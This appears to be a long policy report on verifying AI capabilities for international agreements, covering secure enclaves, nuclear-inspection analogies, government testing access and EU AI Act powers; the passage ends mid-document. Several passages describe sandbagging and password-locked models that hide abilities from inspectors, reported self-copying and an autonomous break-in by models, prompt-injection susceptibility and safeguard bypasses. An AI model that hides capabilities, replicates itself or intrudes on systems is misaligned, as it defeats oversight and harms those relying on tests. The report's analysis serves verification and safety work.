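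In the first trial, the human steps took far longer than the automated ones. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, computing and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The 2026 paper still identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

Model size is another limit. Each trial used one H100, but a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would need 13 H100s just to hold its weights. The 2024 team warned that a larger cluster could leak information through the timing of messages between its chips. OpenMined and its partners have not yet demonstrated the method on a trillion-parameter model.

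### Rival states and the chip maker

A company can reasonably assume that Intel or Nvidia will not help a cloud provider steal its test questions, but a state testing a rival's model cannot, because the rival's government may be able to order the chipmaker and the cloud provider to cooperate. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that Huawei has worked on similar features, but American inspectors would trust a Huawei signature no more than China would trust one from Nvidia.

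The host also has physical access to the machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, points out that Nvidia did not design its enclave to withstand advanced physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory, they extracted attestation keys from machines with current Intel processors. A host that did this could read the inspectors' questions and sign any result it chose.

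Security features of this kind have had many other vulnerabilities. Intel counted 55 that were found in 2024 in its own features and AMD's. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Inspectors would need only a few secure chips to run a test, but many more to check what a whole data centre was running.

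### How inspectors could confirm a nuclear warhead

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. If a state promises to dismantle warheads, they have to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. A radiation detector can do this, but its readings also reveal the amount and arrangement of the plutonium inside. An information barrier is a closed box around the detector and its computer that shows only whether the warhead passed the test, usually with a green or red light.

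American scientists demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real plutonium weapon component. It checked properties of the plutonium, including whether its mass exceeded a set minimum. Russian scientists built their own version and demonstrated it at Sarov, a closed nuclear city, in 2009. Both devices worked, but no treaty has yet relied on one to confirm that an object is a warhead.

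Both sides have to trust the same box, which is difficult because the host worries that it secretly records the readings, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the green light. Each therefore wants to be the last to examine it. Once the box has measured a real warhead, it may contain secret data, so the host will not let the inspector take it away.

Britain and Norway, which began working on a joint device in 2007, found a partial answer. They planned to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser instead built a device around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II, because its designers were very unlikely to have planned to cheat in a future warhead inspection. The 6502 is also simple enough to examine, with a few thousand transistors compared with 80 billion in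 an H100.

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston had proposed a way to keep the secret from being measured in 2014. Inspectors would fire neutrons through a warhead onto a row of detectors. Beforehand, the host would secretly load each detector with a count chosen so that a real warhead brings every total to the same number, 1,000 in this invented example.

| Detector | Secret starting count | Real warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
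|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Centre | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 850 | 1,150 |
| Right | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals. A real warhead brings every detector to 1,000, which reveals nothing about its design, while a fake produces different totals. To stop the host from picking starting counts that suit a fake, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on the suspect item and which to use on a warhead already known to be real. This is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. A team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the idea in 2016 with blocks of aluminium and steel, using detectors that contained no electronics. The method still requires one warhead that everyone accepts as real.

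Cryptographers can make zero-knowledge proofs for AI too. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists them among the techniques OpenMined uses. An owner could prove that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing its weights or relying on a chip maker. But the owner would have to see the inspector's question to compute the answer, so this method would keep only the weights secret.

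The warhead comparison also understates the difficulty of inspecting AI models. A host that wants credit for dismantling a warhead wants the inspector to recognise it, whereas a host under a capability limit wants its model to look weak. Unlike plutonium, a model can perform below its actual capability while being tested.

### One side's chips in the other side's building

Baker and colleagues suggest an alternative to the shared box. The tester would supply, guard and operate the chips. The model's owner would control the room, block radio signals, supervise the operators, search people as they left and let out only the agreed result. The tester could then trust the chips and the owner could trust the room, because each had supplied its own part.

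This seems the most promising arrangement for rival states, because neither has to trust the other's hardware. The owner still has to load its weights onto a rival's chips, and, as with the warhead detectors, would probably refuse to let those chips leave afterwards. That loss would be minor, since 13 H100s would cost $390,000 at Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 each. An insider could still take a bribe to smuggle out the weights, but the owner already runs that risk in its own data centres.

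### Is the tested model the one in use?

A state could submit a weak model for testing and run a stronger one elsewhere. To catch this, Scher and Thiergart propose that chips compute and sign a hash of the weights and code during the test and whenever they run a model afterwards. An inspector can then compare the hashes without seeing either model. Inspectors could also repeat part of the training to confirm that the weights came from a declared training run.

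Changing a single weight changes a model's hash, so every routine update would look like a new model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a tamper-proof log of changes, which could show that the running model differs only slightly from the tested one.

However, a small change to the weights can cause a large change in ability, as in the example of the Canadian defence ministry. If a log covered the ministry's chips, inspectors could use it to detect the extra training, but they would have to test the new version to find out what it could do.

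Baker and colleagues propose that chips sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which model produced which output. Developers have already built a limited version of this. It is harder to stop an operator from running a second model and deleting its certificates. Baker and colleagues outline system software that would prevent this, but it would need chips that start only with approved software and that nobody can secretly tamper with. They would also tap the cables between chips and measure the power the chips use, then compare the total activity with the declared work.

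Accounting for chip use would have to be precise. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. By the MIRI draft's estimates, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's limit, takes about 280,000 chip-hours. Inspectors who could not explain 4% of the month's chip-hours might therefore have missed a run of that size.

Running a finished model can take far fewer chips. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one, while Baker and colleagues' plan is mainly for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. They think certificates and cable taps might also work at a small scale, but power measurements probably would not.

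Intelligence agencies might notice if a state was using a much better model than it had declared, for example from its effects on the economy. But a rival would worry most about the model's use in AI research and cyber operations, which Scher and Thiergart warn could be difficult to detect.

### What an enclave test can miss

Experts usually bring out a model's full ability by trying something, looking at the result and changing their approach, rather than by using a fixed list of questions. In an enclave, both sides must approve each new piece of code. At the 2024 trial's speed of 28 minutes per test, 50 attempts would take more than 23 hours, and rivals would spend much longer arguing over the code. The two sides could save time by approving a large package of tests in advance, but testers would then have to guess which approaches would work.

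The owner could also make the model underperform on the tests. The check on the hidden code ensures that the code cannot send the questions out of the enclave, but not that it lets the model do its best. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers can also train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Such a model would pass the hash comparison, because the state would run exactly the weights that inspectors had tested. The state's staff could then use the hidden ability by including the password in their prompts.

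In those experiments, further training on a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability. Inspectors would therefore want to train a copy of the model inside the enclave and test the result. Scher and Thiergart think this is possible, but they think it would be complicated to specify which code the two sides approve and what the testers may learn from it. They suggest that human inspectors in a secure data centre might be more practical for such work. Those inspectors would remember what they had seen, which would be a problem for the model's owner.

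### An AI inspector

An AI inspector might avoid that problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest that rival states could jointly build an "evaluations bot" that would have direct access to the weights, run experiments and train copies of the model. It would release only the conclusion, and the states could erase everything else. This would combine an expert's flexibility with an enclave's secrecy. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart guessed that AI systems able to do this kind of confidential work were one to four years away.

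The technical skill no longer seems far off, since METR has found that public models can complete some software tasks that take people more than a day. Trust is harder to establish, because each state would fear that the other had trained the bot to favour its own side. Reading the bot's weights would not settle this, because nobody can reliably find hidden behaviour that way. The bot would also have to resist manipulation by the model it was testing and by the people who had trained that model. Scher and Thiergart say that AI systems would need to become harder to trick before states could rely on them for this.

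Each state could instead build its own inspector, with both run in isolation and allowed to report only yes or no. A dishonest inspector could give a false answer, but it could not reveal much else. If both inspectors agreed, the result would be fairly convincing. If only the American inspector found that a Chinese model was over the limit, the two governments would have an ordinary dispute, with less evidence to argue about because the inspectors had kept it secret.

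If states may not build AI above a certain capability level, that limit would also apply to the AI they use for inspections. The inspecting AI would then have to find the hidden abilities of a model that might be more capable than itself.

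## How governments test frontier models now and whom they admit

The closest thing to an international capability inspection today is testing by invitation, in which a company lets government scientists try a model before releasing it to customers. Britain's testing is international because most of the models it tests are American.

*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits Britain's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests since it was founded in November 2023. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

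The two institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. Each institute ran its own tests of skills such as hacking, biology and software development, and shared early findings with the model's developer. They could routinely get around Claude's safeguards with publicly known tricks. In both reports, they warned that they had limited time for testing.

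These tests would be weak as inspections. The company decides which model to declare, which version to hand over and how long the testers get. A bad result does not oblige anyone to act, so the institutes need no procedure for disputed findings, and companies and governments have found the tests easy to accept.

### Several testers, one model

Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, and in November 2024 a group of them formed an international network. In their first joint exercise, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, tendency to invent facts and command of several languages. Meta had already published the weights, so the testers did not need its permission. They mainly wanted to compare methods, because a model's score depends partly on the test setup.

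Testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same models. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, recounts that researchers at Fudan University found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. Both testers were Chinese, so national rivalry does not explain the difference. An American and a Chinese institute would have the same technical reasons to disagree, and political ones as well.

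The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. According to NIST, the network has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI. Shared methods would remove some disagreements, but the network cannot order a test or overrule a member.

### Testing Chinese models without permission

CAISI can test many Chinese models more thoroughly than most outsiders can test American ones, because the Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads the weights has every level of access described earlier except entry to the developer's facility, and the developer never sees the test questions. Testing also exposes no new secrets, since the model is already public.

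CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. NIST says the testers first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on difficult science questions to rule out mistakes in the setup. They capped the model at 500,000 weighted tokens per task on one software test and a million on two others. A higher cap might have raised the scores.

Britain joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures whether a model that knows about a software flaw can build a working attack on it. The table also uses Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) for Kimi K3's overall score, and dig.watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* and Axios' *AI standards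 institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) for the earliest test.

| Models tested | Comparison | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, 2025 | Four American models on 19 benchmarks | American models led on nearly all; DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in its work |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Chinese Communist Party talking points, in several languages | It agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English |
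| DeepSeek V4 | American models over time | The best American models led the best Chinese ones by about eight months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Leading American models, unnamed | 32.2% overall, against an American average of 76.2% |

Some of these findings would interest any inspectorate, but the 2025 evaluation also compared prices and counted how often models repeated inaccurate claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, which would not. NIST reported that Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, introduced it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". An American company choosing a supplier may want all this information, but China could hardly accept a verdict on treaty compliance from a body whose minister uses its results to promote American products.

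Three months after the joint test found Kimi K3 far behind, Moonshot's next model had put that result out of date. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the reduction lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own measure of hacking ability from 90.5% to 81%, still more than twice Kimi K3's 33%. The episode suggests that a Chinese company will limit a dangerous ability without an inspector telling it to, though it does not show that the joint test was the reason.

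Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and released the weights on 4 November. In between, people could use the model through Moonshot's service, but as Maier points out, nobody outside could check the company's figures. A developer that never publishes its weights can permanently prevent foreign testers from checking its figures. Testers can still buy access, but the developer can close their accounts or change the model they are using without telling them.

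A capability limit would give developers a new reason to withhold model weights. If a rival could use published weights to prove that a model exceeded the limit, a government that wanted to keep the model would tell its developer not to publish them. Testing without permission would still work for models that nobody was trying to hide.

### Washington decides who may look

The leading American companies keep their weights secret, and in 2026 the US government began to control who could use their newest models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give US officials access to models up to 30 days before release, and said that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6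 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these measures are a licensing system in practice.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A rule based on nationality would seriously obstruct inspection. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a British tester might need a licence in San Francisco as well as in London. A treaty would have to exempt inspectors from such controls, or the host government could use them to end an inspection without formally refusing it.

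By July the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

The British institute lost its early access in September. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later, Politico revealed that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give new models to the British until US agencies had tested them. An official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies", and added that the government wanted to secure American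 systems before sharing the models with partners.

A model that is good at finding software flaws is most useful to defenders before anyone else has it, which is a reason to give it to American testers first. If British testers received it on the same day, they could learn of weaknesses in American systems before anyone had fixed them. An ally would probably report those weaknesses, but a rival's inspectors might not. Even a short head start therefore has military value, and an inspection treaty would take it away.

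The policy would do less to stop a hostile state from getting the models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, said in October that the AI companies could not prevent such a state from stealing them. If he is right, keeping a model from British testers mainly delays an ally's access to it.

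Access resumed after 17 days. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for it privately, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. The companies had been willing to admit British testers for years, but Britain learned that it also needed the US government's permission, and that its only remedy if refused was to persuade that government to change its mind.

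Other governments cannot easily rely on American tests. In early November the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A foreign government that learns a model has passed does not know which abilities the testers tested for or what would have counted as a failure. This is a problem for any treaty under which national institutes accept each other's results.

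### A company as a security risk

On 25 September a US federal appeals court accepted that even an American developer can be a danger to its own government when it upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had made the designation after Anthropic asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

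According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the majority's ruling still stood in mid-November.

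The ruling is about what the Pentagon buys, so it does not settle whether the United States may admit inspectors. It also concerns the power to change a model, which an inspector who only queries the model does not have. But inspectors looking for hidden abilities may need to train a copy of the model, run their own code beside it or install monitoring equipment in a data centre. If the Pentagon cannot trust the American company that built a model not to alter it, it will be hard to persuade the Pentagon to trust a Chinese inspector. This argument is strongest for models already in military use, which gives governments another reason to demand an exemption for them.

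### Canada, Europe and the meaning of "super intelligence"

Most countries have no frontier developer of their own and no institute with Britain's privileges. Bello argues that Canada and the European Union should use a joint summit in Montreal to demand to see the most capable models, including unreleased ones that companies use internally. If AI begins to automate AI research, it will probably do so inside a company first, so a government that sees only released models will find out late.

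Bello also objects to Washington's change of vocabulary. An executive order of 29 September defines "Super Intelligence" as "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'". That definition includes even spam filters, so the term cannot mark a level of ability at which closer checks begin. American officials have pressed other countries to adopt the term. In October the chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee issued a statement that referred to "advanced intelligence technologies" and mentioned neither "Super Intelligence" nor "artificial intelligence".

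This matters less for a treaty than for American law, since a treaty can contain its own definition, as the MIRI draft does. But a promise by the United States never to build "super intelligence" would be absurd under its own order, so negotiators would need another word, and the public would find it harder to tell what the two sides had agreed.

Clearly named thresholds have also changed. Bello recalls that Anthropic once set a safety threshold at a model that could "significantly help" certain groups make chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model met a very literal reading of those words, though it did not think the model posed the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. Governments have changed their rules too. In 2025 the United States revoked an order that required developers to report models trained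 with more than a set amount of compute. China's draft rules for generative AI covered unreleased systems, but the final version in 2023 exempted them.

Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission, including the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, have backed a call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. The call proposes an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Bello replies that states cannot meet over a threshold that they have not defined or that a model has crossed without their knowledge.

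Bello is right that visibility has to come before any collective response. But the British episode suggests that a joint demand to the companies would not be enough. If Washington can stop Anthropic from showing a model to Britain, America's closest ally, Canada and the EU need an agreement with Washington too. They have less to offer than Britain, whose testers have already helped find flaws in American models.

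### What the two powers have said

The American government has rejected international control of AI, though it has been willing to let AI help with inspections. In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to build an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. A day later, at the Security Council, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI or govern it globally.

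Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and they signed a self-regulation agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His position may be shifting. On 9 October his AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which gives the US government more information but gives other governments none.

China has expressed more support for international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, supports talks within the United Nations on a body to govern AI, and calls for tests and assessments based on levels of risk. It also insists on respect for national sovereignty and on every country's equal right to develop AI. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai.

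Neither Chinese proposal offers foreigners access to Chinese models. A government can support a global body, risk-based testing and national sovereignty together if each country tests its own models and the global body writes the standards. That arrangement is closer to the 2023 certification plan than to an inspectorate that could overrule Beijing. The two governments disagree about the institution, which one rejects and the other wants to host, but neither has agreed to admit the other's inspectors.

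### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring them together when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee what he wanted the agreement to contain.

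He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its staff believed, though they remained highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) names the planned agreement the Manchester Compact and sets out four guardrails:

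- People control AI systems, can tell when they go wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third comes closest to inspection. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that the experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". This would be deeper access than the British institute usually gets, and it matches what Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. The MP Liam Byrne asked whether the companies would cooperate, given that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside assessment of its work. Burnham answered that people in the companies had told him that someone needed to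 intervene.

Under the compact as it stands, the experts would check how a developer manages risk. This would not be a capability inspection, because a developer could satisfy them with a model of any ability if its precautions were good enough. The announcement sets no capability limit and does not specify who would appoint the experts, whether military systems are covered or what happens when a developer disputes a finding. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency, and those may fill some of the gaps.

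Despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, Britain has also decided to seek the agreement before passing its own AI law, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. A British law might not reach a model that an American company keeps in America, but without one Britain is asking other states to accept independent checks that it cannot itself require. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

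Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If METR's time horizons keep growing at their recent rate, they will be about ten times longer by the summit.

Britain's claim to be an honest broker rests largely on its institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute is well placed for the role because it has technical talent and does not belong to either AI superpower. China may disagree, because the institute tested Kimi K3 with the American government and depends on American companies for its best access. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Sharing that expertise more widely makes the institute more useful to them, but also gives Washington more reason to worry about what its testers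 learn from American models.

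## The European Union's legal power to test models

The European Union can order developers to give it access to their models and fine those that refuse, whereas Britain can test a model only if the developer agrees. The EU's power comes from *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, which covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

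The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that the Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models. France, for example, can therefore neither supervise a French model under these rules nor exempt it. This makes the AI Office an inspectorate above the state, and it applies a legal category based on capability. Being in that category only gives a model's developer extra duties, which are to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

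### How the Act classifies models

Article 51 classifies a model with "high-impact capabilities" as a model with systemic risk. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as AI improves, and a model that met it in 2024 might not meet it in 2027, although it would be just as useful to an attacker.

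A definition that covers whichever models are most advanced suits a law meant to monitor the newest models, which people understand least. It would not work for a ban, because a treaty that prohibited the most advanced models would always prohibit the best model in the world, however weak it was.

In practice, the Act relies on compute and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The total includes compute used for later stages such as fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months.

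The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the July 2026 text. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a training run of that size now produces a model that would have needed about 13 times as much compute when the Act entered into force in August 2024.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, how autonomously it works and how many people use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. A popular model can therefore be designated without being unusually capable. That is reasonable for a market regulator, but a treaty on capability would have to leave out the criterion based on user numbers.

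### One company, two models

Suppose a Danish company plans a large model in March 2027. It will use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main training run, 1.5 × 10²⁴ for generating synthetic data and 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which passes the threshold even though no single stage does. The company also sells an older, smaller model, trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that 12,000 European businesses use.

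The dates below are invented. Article 52 sets all the time limits except the one for going to court, which comes from the EU's founding treaties and the court's rules.

| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company settles its plan for the large model and knows the total will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | |
| Mid-March | It notifies the Commission and argues against classification | Two weeks |
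| 10 June | The Commission rejects the argument | None |
| 20 August | Last day to challenge the rejection in the EU's General Court | Two months, plus ten days |
| 1 October | The Commission designates the small model | None |
| 1 April 2028 | The company can first ask for a reassessment of the small model | Six months |
| 1 June 2028 | The Commission keeps the designation | None |
| 1 December 2028 | The company can ask again | Six months |

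The Commission could learn of a model only after it has been trained, even if the developer meets the two-week limit. By the MIRI draft's estimates of computing speed, 10,000 H100s could perform all the computation for the large model in about 12 days.

In its notification, the company can argue that the large model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), this argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. The company's best argument is probably that smaller versions score far below the leading models, so the finished model will too. But it has to submit the argument with its notification, possibly before it has a finished model to test.

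If the developer does not support its argument well enough, the Commission can reject it, and the presumption stands. The Commission does not have to prove that the model is highly capable. Placing the burden of proof on the developer is sensible here, because a mistake would only give it extra work.

Article 52 offers reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated, like the small one. The company would have to give reasons that had arisen since the designation, such as the loss of most of its business users. Article 52 gives no such right for the large model, which entered the class through the compute presumption. The Commission could presumably reconsider that model anyway, but going to court is the company's more certain remedy.

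The classification stays in force during a court challenge unless the judges suspend it. On technical questions, EU courts usually check whether the Commission got the facts right, followed the procedure and avoided an obvious error. They do not normally replace its technical judgement with their own. The Commission would therefore largely decide how capable the model was.

The court might also rule too late to help the company. If a ruling took 18 months, AI time horizons would double five times at METR's recent rate, making them 32 times longer. Even if the company won, few customers would still want the model by then.

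### What triggers a test

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to check whether a developer is meeting its duties, if the documents and answers the Office has requested are not enough. The second is to investigate the risks from a model in the systemic-risk class. The Office must consult the AI Board, where each member state has a representative, but doesn't need its consent. No government can veto a test, whereas the United States and China could veto a challenge inspection under the MIRI draft.

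Under the Act, some investigations can begin with an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Article 90 allows the panel to issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), one of the panel's rules, requires a simple majority of the members, or 31 experts, to issue an alert.

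The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 13 panel members from outside the EU, including two Americans and one Chinese expert, and allows at most three members from any country. Members serve in a personal capacity. Because an alert from the panel does not force the Commission to act, it is easier to let foreigners take part in raising one.

### How much access the EU can demand

The Act mentions only interfaces, source code and other technical means. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of detailed rules in force since 10 August, goes much further. The Commission can request:

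- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a test
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the testing. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for answering the testers' questions, so that a developer cannot obstruct them through delay.

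The testers can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record their activity. This keeps the test questions secret without a secure enclave. But it also prevents the developer from checking what the testers looked at, and Daley thinks a state would need to be able to check this before admitting a rival's monitors. A company can accept the restriction because EU law binds the testers to secrecy and the company can complain to a court, but a state would probably want to keep the logs running.

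The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider whether they can protect confidential information and what ties they have to AI companies, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. Those ties may count against some of the most experienced testers, who gained much of their experience by working with AI companies. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

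The request for access must give reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €200 million in turnover could therefore owe €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, while one with €20 billion could owe €600 million. The larger company might accept that fine to keep its weights secret.

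The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. In urgent cases, it can block a model before formal proceedings begin if there is an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

### Secret evidence and surprise visits

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. The company also has a right to see the evidence, which may include other firms' secrets.

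The implementing regulation lets a few named outside lawyers and technical experts read the documents without redactions. These advisers are not allowed to show the documents to the company that hired them. If an adviser joins the company within three years of the investigation, the adviser and the company must both tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers.

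This partly addresses the problem in METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the most informative evidence was too sensitive to publish, because someone on the accused side can examine the evidence and challenge it. But a state would have to trust the other side's advisers to keep secrets from their own government.

The rules do not mention entering a company's buildings to evaluate a model. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, lets AI Office officials enter business premises to inspect certain AI systems, the products that companies build on models. These include many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which should cover the best-known chatbots. Officials can also copy data, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if necessary. A national judge can check that the use of force is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot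 decide whether the inspection is needed.

This is a large transfer of power from the member states, but officials may enter only premises inside the EU, and the leading American companies could train and store their models elsewhere. The amendments also left the articles on evaluating models unchanged, so the AI Office can search a company's Dublin office because of its chatbot but has to ask for technical access to study the model behind it.

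### Use of the power since August 2026

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

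The AI Office does not appear to have ordered an evaluation under Article 92, although it could have begun one without announcing it. Under the European Commission's guidance on its enforcement powers, technical discussions with companies are the first choice, and formal powers are for cases where discussions are not enough. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office was still asking experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

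Some politicians want the Office to move faster. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people had lost control of models.

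Benifei's complaint points to a limit on the whole system, because the power to test helps only if the testers know which model to ask for and when. An office of this size depends heavily on companies and whistleblowers for that information.

### Models the EU cannot test

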